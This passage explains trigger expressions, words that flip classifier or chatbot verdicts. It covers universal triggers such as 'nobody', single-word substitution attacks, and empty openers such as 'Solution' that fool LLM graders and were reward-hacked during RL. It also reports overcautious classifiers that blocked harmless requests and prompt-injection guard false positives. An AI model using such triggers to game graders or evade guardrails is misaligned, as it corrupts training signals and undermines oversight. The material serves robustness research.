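# Word combinations that make a particular language model fail, and why testing misses them

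## What a trigger expression is

A language model is a computer program that uses patterns in a very large body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. Most people know such models as chatbots, but companies also use them to separate spam from ordinary mail, complaints from praise, and abusive messages from harmless ones. A model that assigns text to categories is called a classifier, and so is a general chatbot when someone asks it for a verdict, such as whether a message breaks the rules. Some of these systems work normally on almost every text but fail when a particular word, phrase or combination of words appears. An expression that has this effect is called a trigger expression. Some trigger expressions arise by accident in training, while others are planted deliberately.

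### From text to verdict

Suppose a school club's chat service runs every message through a moderation classifier before the other members can read it. A member writes, "Bring the blue folder to the library on Tuesday." A small program called the tokenizer first splits this message into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. It usually keeps common words such as "the" whole but may split a rarer word into two or three pieces. The tokens a model can handle make up its vocabulary. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) examines classifiers with vocabularies of about 30,000 tokens.

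The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of often several hundred numbers known as the token's embedding. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors. The network combines the vectors layer by layer, so that its internal representation of "folder" comes to depend on "blue" and "library" as well. At the end it reduces everything to one number, the logit. A high logit counts towards "abusive" and a low one towards "harmless". A standard formula turns the logit z into a value between 0 and 1:

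p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the message about the folder gets a logit of −3, so p is about 0.05. If the service's operator has set the threshold at 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0, the message goes through. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.04, the service would hold the same message back, even though the model hadn't changed. A classifier with more than two categories computes one logit for each and picks the category with the highest. A chatbot asked for a yes or no computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setup the verdict is whichever of "yes" and "no" has the higher logit.

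The label doesn't show how close the logit was to the threshold. An edit that moves the logit from −6 to −1 doesn't change the label, while one that moves it from −0.1 to 0.1 reverses the label. A flip is a reversal caused by an edit that should not matter.

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set. They train the model on some of the texts that people have labelled, then measure how often its labels match the human ones on the rest. This accuracy estimates how often the classifier will be right on further texts from the same input distribution, meaning the probability of each possible text turning up. One of the news classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained reached 93.7 per cent, or about 63 mistakes per thousand articles. The figure is an average over the test articles, so an expression that occurs in none of them doesn't affect it. The same researchers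 found that classifiers with similar accuracy could differ a great deal in how easily substituting a single word changed their labels.

### Three conditions

If the club member writes "teal" where the first message had "blue", the logit rises from −3 to 2 and the classifier holds the message back. Whether "teal" is a trigger expression depends on three conditions.

An expression counts as a trigger only if it changes the model's output. A classifier must give a different label, while a chatbot may break off its answer, produce nonsense or contradict the answer it gives to the same question without the expression. Chatbots often pick their words partly at random, so a single odd answer proves little, and a tester has to ask the question several times both with and without the expression.

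The meaning of the expression must not justify the change. A person who understands the task would give both messages the same label, because calling a folder teal instead of blue doesn't make a message more abusive. Whether an expression meets this condition depends on human judgement and on the task.

An expression is a trigger only if comparable wordings don't cause the same change. If "green", "navy" and "turquoise" also get the message held back, the classifier has a problem with colours or folders, and "teal" is only the first example someone noticed. The comparison should include words about as rare as "teal", because a classifier that fails on any unusual word has a general weakness rather than a specific trigger.

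Let f(x) be the label that a model f gives to a text x containing the expression e, and let x[e→c] be the same text with a comparable wording c in place of e. Then e is a trigger expression for f in that text if f(x) differs from f(x[e→c]) for the comparable wordings that the tester tries, while a competent reader would label all the versions alike. The expression may be a single word, a phrase, or several separated words that are harmless individually.

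### Neighbouring kinds of failure

Classifiers also make ordinary errors, most of which aren't caused by any one expression. A sentiment classifier, which sorts texts into positive and negative, may mistake "Lovely, another rehearsal cancelled" for praise. It will probably make the same mistake with "Wonderful, one more rehearsal called off", because the difficulty is the sarcasm, and replacing any single expression won't correct the error.

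Adversarial examples are more similar to trigger expressions. An adversarial example, in the usual sense that Xu and colleagues follow, is a text in which someone has changed a few words but not the meaning, so that the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker typically tries changes to one sentence until the label flips, and the successful change may have no effect in another sentence. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for sequences of tokens that work in front of any text in a dataset. Let L be a number that shrinks as the model moves towards the wrong label that the attacker wants. To attack one sentence t, the attacker looks for added words a that make L(a, t) small. A universal attack differs mathematically only in that the attacker looks for words that make the average of L(a, t) over all the sentences t small.

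A trigger expression need not go that far. It may work only in texts on a certain subject, but it has to be reusable. Separate attacks can turn out to use the same expression. Xu and colleagues noticed that many of the adversarial sentences they examined contained the same word in different positions. Inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news. "Online" is a good candidate for a trigger expression, though a slightly doubtful one, because a reader might grant that the word leans towards technology. The third condition would require a comparison with "digital" or "by telephone".

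A learned shortcut is a pattern in the training data that a model relies on instead of doing the task itself. Wallace and colleagues studied models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labelled nearly all the sentences that had followed from the first as contradictions. "Never" had much the same effect on accuracy, and they showed that their triggers match known biases in the dataset. The effect of "nobody" therefore looks more like a rule about negative words than a fault in one of them, and putting a negation before a sentence arguably does change its meaning. But "championship", which is unrelated to negation, was on the same list of effective words. A shortcut can also depend on a single word, in which case the shortcut is the cause and the trigger expression is its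 visible effect.

A backdoor is a response to a trigger expression that someone deliberately trained into a model. It can meet all three conditions and look from outside exactly like a failure that arose by accident.

### "Good" and "awful"

When "awful" replaces "good" in "The acting was good", a sentiment classifier should change its output from positive to negative. The change in meaning justifies this, and "dreadful" or "terrible" would have the same effect, so "awful" is not a trigger expression here.

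An automatic search for flips will constantly find changes that alter the meaning of the text as well as the model's label. Wallace and colleagues used a word list to keep sentiment words out of their search, to avoid what they called "degenerate triggers", such as "amazing" added to a negative review. Xu and colleagues' basic count records a flip whenever a substitution changes a correct label, whatever it does to the meaning, so it would include replacing "good" with "awful". They checked meaning later, when they assembled actual adversarial examples. They required the embeddings of the original and altered sentences to have a similarity above 0.8, where the maximum is 1, and then gave examples to human raters.

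The raters' answers show how much the second condition matters. They judged that 93 per cent of the film reviews and 87 per cent of the news items altered by Xu and colleagues' single-word method kept their original label. For TextFooler, an older method that may change several words, only 69 per cent of the film reviews did. In nearly a third of those reviews, the alteration had changed the correct label, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Comparing embeddings does little to prevent this, because changing one decisive word can change the correct label while leaving the rest of the review the same.

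Whether "awful" can justifiably change a classifier's label also depends on the task. A classifier that sorts news by topic should put both "The bank had a good quarter" and "The bank had an awful quarter" under business, so a change of label would be unjustified. It would also be unjustified for the club's moderation classifier to change its label because someone complains that the soup was awful. A single list of words whose effects are always legitimate would therefore not suit every classifier.

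### The "David Mayer" episode

In late November 2024, when users asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, "Who is David Mayer?", it broke off partway through its answer, erased the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) adds that questions about "David de Rothschild", the name of one suspected target, caused no such problem. From the user's point of view, this case meets all three conditions, because the output changed, nothing about such an ordinary name explained the change, and a comparable name did not have the same effect.

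One early explanation was that the fault lay inside the model. In *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suspected a "glitch token". Glitch tokens are under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never occurred in its training, and they can cause erratic output.

The evidence suggests that a tool outside the model caused the error. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error also appeared when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The request didn't contain the name in its normal order, so something must have reacted to the text that the model was producing. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that the names did not affect output through OpenAI's programming interface or its test site for developers.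 This is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because a chatbot and a programming interface may run different versions of a model. OpenAI told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name".

The repair is also consistent with a list of names. By 3 December "David Mayer" worked again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that several other names still failed. Removing one entry from a list would produce that result immediately, whereas retraining the model to recover on one name and still fail on the others would be an odd way to make the repair.

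By OpenAI's own account, then, a component separate from the language model was responsible. It was very likely a plain string filter, a rule that searches the text for a fixed sequence of letters, but this is an inference because OpenAI's statement did not explain how the tool recognised names. Ars Technica states that a "hard-coded filter" stopped the output, while The Wall Street Journal writes more cautiously that the behaviour "suggests" a blunt if-then rule.

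The reasons these names were on the list are less certain. Ars Technica links the practice to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked the name of Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, in response to a deletion request. But the law professor Jonathan Zittrain had made no such demand, and the name of Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, caused no error when Ars Technica tried it.

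"David Mayer" was thus a trigger for the product but, as far as anyone has shown, not a trigger expression for the model. Such faults are older than language models. In 1996 a profanity filter at the internet provider AOL kept residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. An engineer can find this kind of fault by reading the filter's list and remove it by deleting a line, but there is no such line to delete when training has spread a response over a network's numerical values.

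Testers still have to distinguish a filter blocking a question from the model failing it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that do office work, reports that several vendors run a filter in front of the model that can end a run before the model answers. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the 14 questions that reached the model and were answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Those 14 are not a random sample, so they don't show how it would have done on the rest. But the high scores make it implausible that the blocked attempts reflect a lack of ability, which is what a tester who recorded only "failed" would have concluded.

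The filter may also be a trained classifier rather than a list of strings. Xu and colleagues point out that companies now use text classifiers as guardrails on the output of language models. If an innocent word makes such a guardrail block a text, and comparable words do not, the word does count as a trigger expression for the guardrail.

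## Single words and fixed phrases that flip a verdict

The simplest trigger expression is a single word that makes a model answer wrongly almost wherever it appears. Wallace and colleagues showed in 2019 how strong such a word can be. They searched for input-independent triggers, which should work in any text of a dataset.

### One word in front of any sentence

Their clearest results come from SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs on which they found the effect of "nobody". The correct label for a pair is "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, as "A woman is making music" follows from "A woman is playing the violin on a stage". The label is "contradiction" if the sentences can't both be true, and "neutral" if the second could be true or false given the first.

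Three models were right on an average of 89.94 per cent of entailment pairs. Adding the word "championship" to the start of the second sentence reduced that average to 0.55 per cent, and "nobody", "never", "sad" and "scared" each reduced it to below 1 per cent. Wallace and colleagues had used only two of the models to find these words, so the effect carried over to the third.

The wrong label depended on the word. In the model that "nobody" pushed towards "contradiction", adding "championship" changed the answer to "neutral" on 98.4 per cent of the entailment pairs, and adding "sad" did so on 94.2 per cent. The change is easier to justify for "sad" than for "championship". A reader who took "sad" to describe the violinist would also answer "neutral", since the first sentence doesn't mention that detail.

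Contradictions were much harder to flip. Even the most effective words lowered the three models' accuracy on them by only about 8 to 19 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed word added to the front of the second sentence in each pair can't increase that overlap, so it does little to push the pair towards "entailment".

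To find out where the triggers came from, they calculated how strongly each word in the dataset goes with each label. The measure is called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

A word's association score with a label is zero if the two occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. "Nobody" had the highest score for "contradiction". The researchers then took high-ranking words straight from the dataset, without searching the model. "No", "tv" and "naked" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26, 1.45 and 3.77 per cent respectively. A developer could therefore have found these words by counting. Counting would have missed "adoptive", however, which the search picked out for the neutral label even though it ranked only at the 27th percentile.

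Verdicts on film reviews were harder to flip. Adding a single word to the front of positive reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 46 per cent. The phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" cut it to 29.1 per cent, and a string of ten words cut it to 13 per cent. All these classifiers were small networks of types that developers have since largely replaced.

### Counting the sentences a word can flip

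This kind of search finds a few very effective words but doesn't show how the rest of the vocabulary behaves. In a study published in the journal *Expert Systems* in July 2025, Xu and colleagues asked how many sentences each word in a classifier's vocabulary could flip.

They start from the training sentences that the classifier labels correctly. To test a word w on a sentence, they put w in place of the first word, then in place of the second, and so on to the end. If at least one of these altered sentences gets a wrong label, w flips the sentence. The flip capability of the word, written κ (kappa), is the share of sentences that it flips:

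κ(w) = sentences that w flips / all correctly labelled sentences

The classifier's robustness, written ρ (rho), is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which the word does not flip the verdict at any position. Suppose the school club from the previous section tests its moderation classifier with four harmless messages and a vocabulary of three words.

| Message | "teal" | "lantern" | "Thursday" |
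|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the blue folder to the library | flip | flip | no flip |
| Rehearsal starts at six tonight | flip | no flip | no flip |
| Who has the spare keys? | flip | no flip | no flip |
| Thanks for clearing up yesterday | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| **κ** | **0.75** | **0.25** | **0** |

The table has twelve pairs. Four are flips and eight are not, so ρ is 8/12, or about 0.67. The average of the three κ values is 1/3, and subtracting it from 1 gives the same result. Xu and colleagues prove that this always holds:

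ρ = 1 − average of κ(w) over all words in the vocabulary

The proof is short because both quantities count the same flips. Averaging κ adds up these flips word by word and divides by the number of pairs, which gives ρ.

A word flips a message if it works in at least one position, so "teal" counts the same for the first message whether it works in one of the seven positions or in all of them. A κ of 0.75 therefore means that somebody who can choose the position can get three of the four messages blocked. It doesn't mean that a member who happens to write "teal" has a 75 per cent chance of having a message blocked.

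### Every word in every position

Xu and colleagues carried out the full count on two classifiers built from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One sorted news items into four topics, and the other sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The average news item had 43 words, so a 30,000-word vocabulary allows about 1.3 million possible substitutions per item. Processing a sample of 1,000 training examples took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news and 115 hours for the shorter film reviews. For their other experiments, the researchers used a shortcut: they estimated which substitutions were worth trying from the classifier's gradients.

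The full count gave a ρ of 90.9 per cent for news and 83.8 per cent for film reviews, so an average word could flip 9.1 per cent of the news items and 16.2 per cent of the reviews. The top 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary, about 30 words, could flip as much as 38.7 per cent of the news items and 49.4 per cent of the reviews. Even ordinary words had some effect, since 95 per cent of the vocabulary could flip at least 6.5 per cent of the news items and 12.4 per cent of the reviews.

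Nearly every word has some effect, probably more because of the method than because of the words themselves. A substitution removes one word as well as adding another. In "The acting was good", only "good" signals approval, so replacing it with "carpet" or "seven" may turn the verdict negative. Almost any word can flip such a sentence by replacing the word that decided the verdict. Because κ doesn't separate the effect of removing the old word from the effect of adding the new one, a word's κ is most informative when compared with the average. The top words were about four times as effective as average on news and three times as effective on film reviews.

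The same problem complicates a result from a third dataset, on hate speech. Its BERT classifier had the highest accuracy (94.5 per cent) and the lowest robustness (at most 72.6 per cent) of the four that Xu and colleagues trained. This may reveal a real weakness, but a hateful message may also depend on a single slur. Replacing that slur with "carpet" makes the message harmless, so many of the flips may be correct decisions.

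Some words nevertheless have an effect of their own. Xu and colleagues found one, "online", in the output of older attack methods. Those methods can change as many words as they need, but often one was enough. On film reviews, 66.2 per cent of the successful attacks by one method, CLARE, changed a single word. Xu and colleagues then built an attack that uses one word at a time from the 50 with the highest estimated κ. It succeeded on 82.7 per cent of the correctly labelled news items and 93.5 per cent of the film reviews. These rates are far above the κ of any single word because different words flip different sentences.

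### Does the meaning survive?

The main objection to κ is that it counts flips without checking meaning or fluency. Replacing "good" with "awful" in a film review should flip the verdict, but that flip counts in full, as does one produced by an ungrammatical string of words. A classifier could even score as less robust because it had become more attentive to words that matter.

The human ratings address part of this objection. The single-word attack preserved the correct label in 87 per cent of the news items and 93 per cent of the film reviews, against 82 and 83 per cent for CLARE, which is allowed to change more words. If the rated examples are typical, the fault is still serious, because the attack could flip the verdict on roughly 72 per cent of the correctly labelled news items and 87 per cent of the reviews without changing the right answer.

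But the raters did not see the flips that κ counts. For each sentence, the attack collected up to 50 successful substitutions and kept the one with the best combined score for similarity and fluency. The raters judged these selected sentences, and still rated their fluency at only about 3.4 out of 5 on news and 3.5 on film reviews. The share of justified changes among all the flips behind κ could be much larger than 7 or 13 per cent. A high κ is therefore a reason to examine a word, and the examination needs comparable words and a human reader.

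The percentages also may not hold for a large chatbot asked for a verdict, because the study tested classifiers built on BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. Both models were already old when the study appeared, and such a classifier learns a single task from a few thousand or a few hundred thousand labelled texts. Retraining on altered sentences made the classifiers' verdicts harder to flip.

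### Graders that accept an empty answer

Large models have a related weakness when they grade other models' answers. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If a simple rule can't check the answers, a second language model grades them. It receives the question, a reference answer and the new response, and returns "yes" (a reward of 1) if the response agrees with the reference or "no" (a reward of 0) if it doesn't.

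Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) found the fault when one of their training runs collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and a standard measure of how far a model has drifted in training rose sharply. The responses consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution after them, yet the grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had consistently accepted them. Reinforcement learning is in effect a search for responses that earn rewards, and it found these easy ones without anyone looking for a trigger expression.

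Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses on various graders: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English phrases, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of these answers any question, so every "yes" is a mistake. The table gives the percentage of primary-school arithmetic problems on which the responses got a "yes" from each of six graders.

| Grader | Blank space | Comma | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | "Respuesta" |
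|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 0.3 | 21.1 | 40.1 | 1.9 |
| o1 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| General-Verifier | 53.4 | 0.7 | 37.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Llama and Qwen accepted nearly everything. Their fault is a general tendency to approve responses without content, so it would be misleading to call "Solution" a trigger expression for them when a comma works about as well. GPT-4o's verdicts depended more on the exact word. It accepted "Solution" for 40.1 per cent of the problems but "Respuesta", which means the same in Spanish, for only 1.9 per cent. The clearest case is General-Verifier, a model trained specifically for grading. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it accepted "Thought process:" 87 per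 cent of the time, "Solution" 0.1 per cent and a full stop never.

The subject of the question matters as well as the wording. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a grader, accepted a blank space as correct for 14.8 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 57.7 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set at secondary-school level. It never did so in a collection of questions from many subjects, so a tester who used only that collection would have missed the failure.

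The same graders did well on real responses. Zhao and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human ones on 500 responses, using a score that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.90 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.88, although Qwen accepted the ten empty responses 66.8 per cent of the time across all five sets of questions.

The error seems to depend partly on including the question in the grader's instructions. When the researchers showed Qwen2.5 72B only the reference answer and the response, its average error rate on the arithmetic problems fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. With the question included, the grader may be checking whether the reference answer fits the question and outputting "yes" because it does, without taking the response into account. Removing the question helped less on a set of open-ended questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3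 to 50.1 per cent, and answers to many such questions can't be graded without seeing the question.

Asking the grader to reason first and then taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce errors. It lowered the overall error rate of Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Using a larger model did not help either. Within the Qwen family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had few false acceptances and agreed well with human verdicts, but the false-acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty responses, but this did not make it a good grader, because its verdicts hardly agreed with human ones.

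Training the grader on examples of the fault worked better. Zhao and colleagues had a model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it "no". They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and made sure the ten test responses were not among them. The smaller of the two graders they trained this way accepted the empty responses 0.1 per cent of the time on average, and 2.9 per cent in the worst combination of response and question set. Its agreement with human verdicts was 0.90.

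The fragments account for less of the improvement than this suggests. An earlier grader, built by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, already had an average error rate of 1.1 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent before that training. Adding the fragments mainly improved the worst case, which had been 11.5 per cent. The test also covers only ten responses, all chosen in advance. "Mental process", a phrase similar to one of the ten, still got a "yes" from GPT-4o on 16.1 per cent of the arithmetic problems, so other effective openings are easy to find, at least for graders without the extra training. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and graders from late 2026 may respond differently.

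### Blocked requests in services people use

Laboratory results would be more convincing alongside a case from a deployed service, ideally one where the provider confirmed that a trained classifier had blocked harmless requests because of a single phrase. Such confirmations are hard to find. Two episodes involving Anthropic's products are similar, but each differs in an important way.

The more precise one concerns Claude Code, a tool for giving Claude programming instructions from a command line. Programmers usually save their changes with a short message describing them. pickles.news' *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* shows that if this message was "add HERMES.md", a request to "say hello" produced an error about having run out of extra usage. With "hermes.md" in lower case, the request went through. The article attributes the error to a string matcher,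 which would make it similar to the "David Mayer" filter. The dependence on capitalization fits that explanation well, and a string matcher would not need a trained classifier.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with trained classifiers that examined requests for signs of dangerous work in fields such as biology and passed suspicious ones to a less capable model. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collects complaints from users. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that a session whose only user input was "hello!" had set off the classifier, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that it flagged the word "cancer". An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards had been too strict.

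The word "hello" probably didn't trigger the classifier. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that the classifier fired in six consecutive sessions, and that Famulare himself concluded it was reacting to the fixed text that Claude Code sends with every message, which includes general instructions and tool descriptions. If he was right, "good morning" would have triggered it too. Some expression in the fixed text might still have been responsible, but finding it would require removing the text piece by piece and retesting.

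Anthropic's own account suggests that "cancer" ran into a broad block on biology, so "diabetes" might well have done the same. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes this choice as a "safety margin", under which the classifiers also fire on requests that Anthropic knows are likely to be harmless.

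On 7 August Anthropic announced that over the previous several weeks it had rewritten the rules defining what the biology classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. This is good evidence that the broad block has narrowed, but much weaker evidence about individual words, because a harmless phrase that few people use could still set off the classifier every time and hardly affect the total.

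## Combinations in which no single word is at fault

Xu and colleagues' κ measures the effect of one word when the rest of the sentence stays the same. A message can still make the model fail even if every word in it passes such a test, because two words may have an effect together that neither has alone.

### Two ways of crossing a threshold

Suppose the school club's moderation classifier holds back messages with a logit above 0 and gives the harmless message "Leave the jacket by the door" a logit of −2. A member could change "jacket" to "umbrella", "door" to "piano", or both, so there are four possible messages. The table gives their logits in two imaginary versions of the classifier.

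| Message | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the jacket by the door | −2 | −2 |
| Leave the umbrella by the door | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Leave the jacket by the piano | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Leave the umbrella by the piano | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Both classifiers hold back only the last message, but for different reasons. In the first, each new word alone adds 0.5 to the logit, and the two together add 3.5. In the second, each new word alone adds 1.2, and the two together add 2.4, which is the sum of their separate effects.

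The interaction of two words A and B is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

interaction = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

Here f is the logit, and "neither" means the message with comparable wordings in both places. All four logits include the base score of −2, which cancels out when the last term is added. For the first classifier, the interaction is 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5. For the second, it is 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.

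A tester who can see the logits can find the second classifier's fault by testing words one at a time. "Umbrella" and "piano" each raise the logit by 1.2, so the tester can predict that the pair will bring it to 0.4, above the threshold. The same calculation for the first classifier gives a logit of −1, which looks safe. Only testing the pair itself reveals the first classifier's fault, and a vocabulary contains far more pairs than words.

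A tester who sees only the labels can't tell the two classifiers apart, because both label the first three messages harmless and the last one abusive. Probabilities can also mislead, because the conversion from logits is nonlinear and can create an apparent interaction. The second classifier's four logits add up exactly, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.12, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.60, and applying the formula to these gives an interaction of about 0.10.

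A good sentiment classifier needs a large interaction between "not" and "bad", because "bad" makes a film review negative and "not bad" makes it mildly positive. An interaction is therefore not a fault in itself, and a combination must meet the same conditions as a single word to be called a trigger expression.

### Harmless texts with suspicious words

Some guardrail classifiers look for prompt injections, which are texts that try to override an operator's instructions to the chatbot. These texts often contain words like "ignore", but so do harmless questions about ignoring a warning in a computer program.

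In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a benchmark called NotInject to measure how often guard models confuse the two. They compared word frequencies in collections of attacks and ordinary requests, and picked words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human raters with security expertise then helped remove words with no particular link to attacks. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining 113 words to write 339 harmless texts, 113 with one of the words, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu reviewed the texts by hand.

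All the texts are harmless, so any flag is a mistake. The table gives the percentage of texts that seven of the tested models flagged. The last column gives the rate for ordinary harmless texts from two other collections.

| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Ordinary harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 94.7 | 92.9 | 96.5 | 65.9 |
| PromptGuard | 97.3 | 100 | 100 | 73.2 |
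| ProtectAI v2 | 23.9 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 13.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.7 | 7.1 | 20.4 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 14.2 | 21.2 | 9.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| InjecGuard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 14.3 |

Deepset and PromptGuard flagged almost everything in NotInject, but they also flagged most ordinary harmless texts, so the suspicious words explain only part of their errors. The results for ProtectAI's model are more informative, because it made relatively few mistakes on ordinary texts but flagged about half of the NotInject texts with two or three suspicious words.

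The rise from one word to three does not by itself show that the words interact, because rates would also rise if each word acted independently. If each word had an independent 23.9 per cent chance of setting off ProtectAI's model, the model would flag 42 per cent of the texts with two words and 56 per cent of those with three. It actually flagged 52 and 54 per cent, and with only 113 texts in each group, the difference is too small to mean much. GPT-4o's rates rise faster than the same calculation predicts (14 and 21 per cent instead of 9 and 13), but its one-word rate is based on only five texts.

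Even a much steeper rise would not prove an interaction. The second classifier in the umbrella example never flags a message with only one of the two words and always flags the message with both, yet its interaction is zero. Error rates count only how often the score crosses the threshold, and the words' separate effects can together be enough to cross it when simply added.

The three groups also differ in the kinds of questions they contain. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 texts with one suspicious word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions, such as those about programming, rise from 16 to 41. A guard model that tends to flag technical questions would make more mistakes in the group with three suspicious words even if the number of suspicious words had no effect.

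NotInject's error rates could be explained by either interaction between the suspicious words or the sum of their separate effects. To find out which, a tester could record the logits for four versions of each text that contains two suspicious words: the original, one with the first word replaced by a comparable word, one with the second replaced, and one with both replaced. Testing every text in the two-word group this way would take 452 runs per model.

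Li and Liu's own repair started from single tokens. They trained a guard model, gave it every token in its vocabulary separately, and noted the ones it labelled as attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing one, two or three of these tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the model from scratch with the new texts included. The share of NotInject texts wrongly flagged fell from 35.7 to 12.7 per cent, and the model became slightly better at catching attacks. Using 2,000 new texts lowered the wrong flags further, to 7.4 per cent, but also reduced the share of attacks caught from 77.4 to 71.1 per cent.

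This check finds tokens that produce the wrong label on their own. It can miss both kinds of combination in the umbrella example, because none of those words crosses the threshold alone. If the check also recorded each token's logit, it could find words whose effects only add up, but not words that interact.

More recent guard models make fewer mistakes on these texts. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 2 of the texts with one suspicious word, 6 with two and 12 with three, and Qwen3Guard flagged 0, 1 and 4. ShieldGemma and the researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. These models look for harmful content in general, so their training probably linked words like "ignore" less closely to the unsafe label. A model can also have few false alarms because it rarely flags anything. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama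 Guard 3 made almost no mistakes on NotInject but caught only 28 per cent of the attacks.

### Two tokens that share a character

The clearest documented failures involve pairs of tokens that meet in the middle of a character. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that several language models often cannot repeat such a pair, even when both tokens seem to have been common in training.

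Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly adds a new token for a frequent pair of existing ones. This procedure ignores where characters begin and end, so some tokens contain only part of a character. Jang and colleagues call these incomplete tokens. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of them in a vocabulary of about 128,000.

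The Devanagari letter "ट", for example, consists of three bytes. One incomplete token contains its first two bytes, and another contains its third byte followed by the whole Chinese character "能". Together they form the valid text "ट能". When the researchers asked Qwen2.5 what this text meant, it replaced "ट" with the symbol for an unreadable character in its answer.

To build such pairs, Jang and colleagues worked out how many bytes each incomplete token was missing or had left over, and matched tokens that completed each other. They converted each pair to text and back, and kept it only if the tokenizer produced the same two tokens, so a user can produce the pair by typing ordinary characters. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 71,000 such pairs. They then chose pairs that mix two writing systems, since these are very unlikely to have occurred in training, and called them improbable bigrams.

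The researchers also had to rule out under-trained tokens as the cause. They ranked each model's tokens by signs of training in their embeddings, discarded the lower half and made as many as 100 pairs from the rest. For comparison, they replaced both tokens in each pair with complete tokens of nearly the same rank.

The models did four tasks with each phrase: repeat it exactly, explain what it means, say whether they know it, and give the output of a short Python program that prints a list of usernames including the phrase. A phrase counted as a failure only if none of the model's four answers reproduced it correctly. The models always chose their most likely next token, so the results did not depend on random sampling.

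The table gives the percentage of phrases that failed. The last column concerns the same phrases as the first, cut into tokens differently.

| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Same phrases, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
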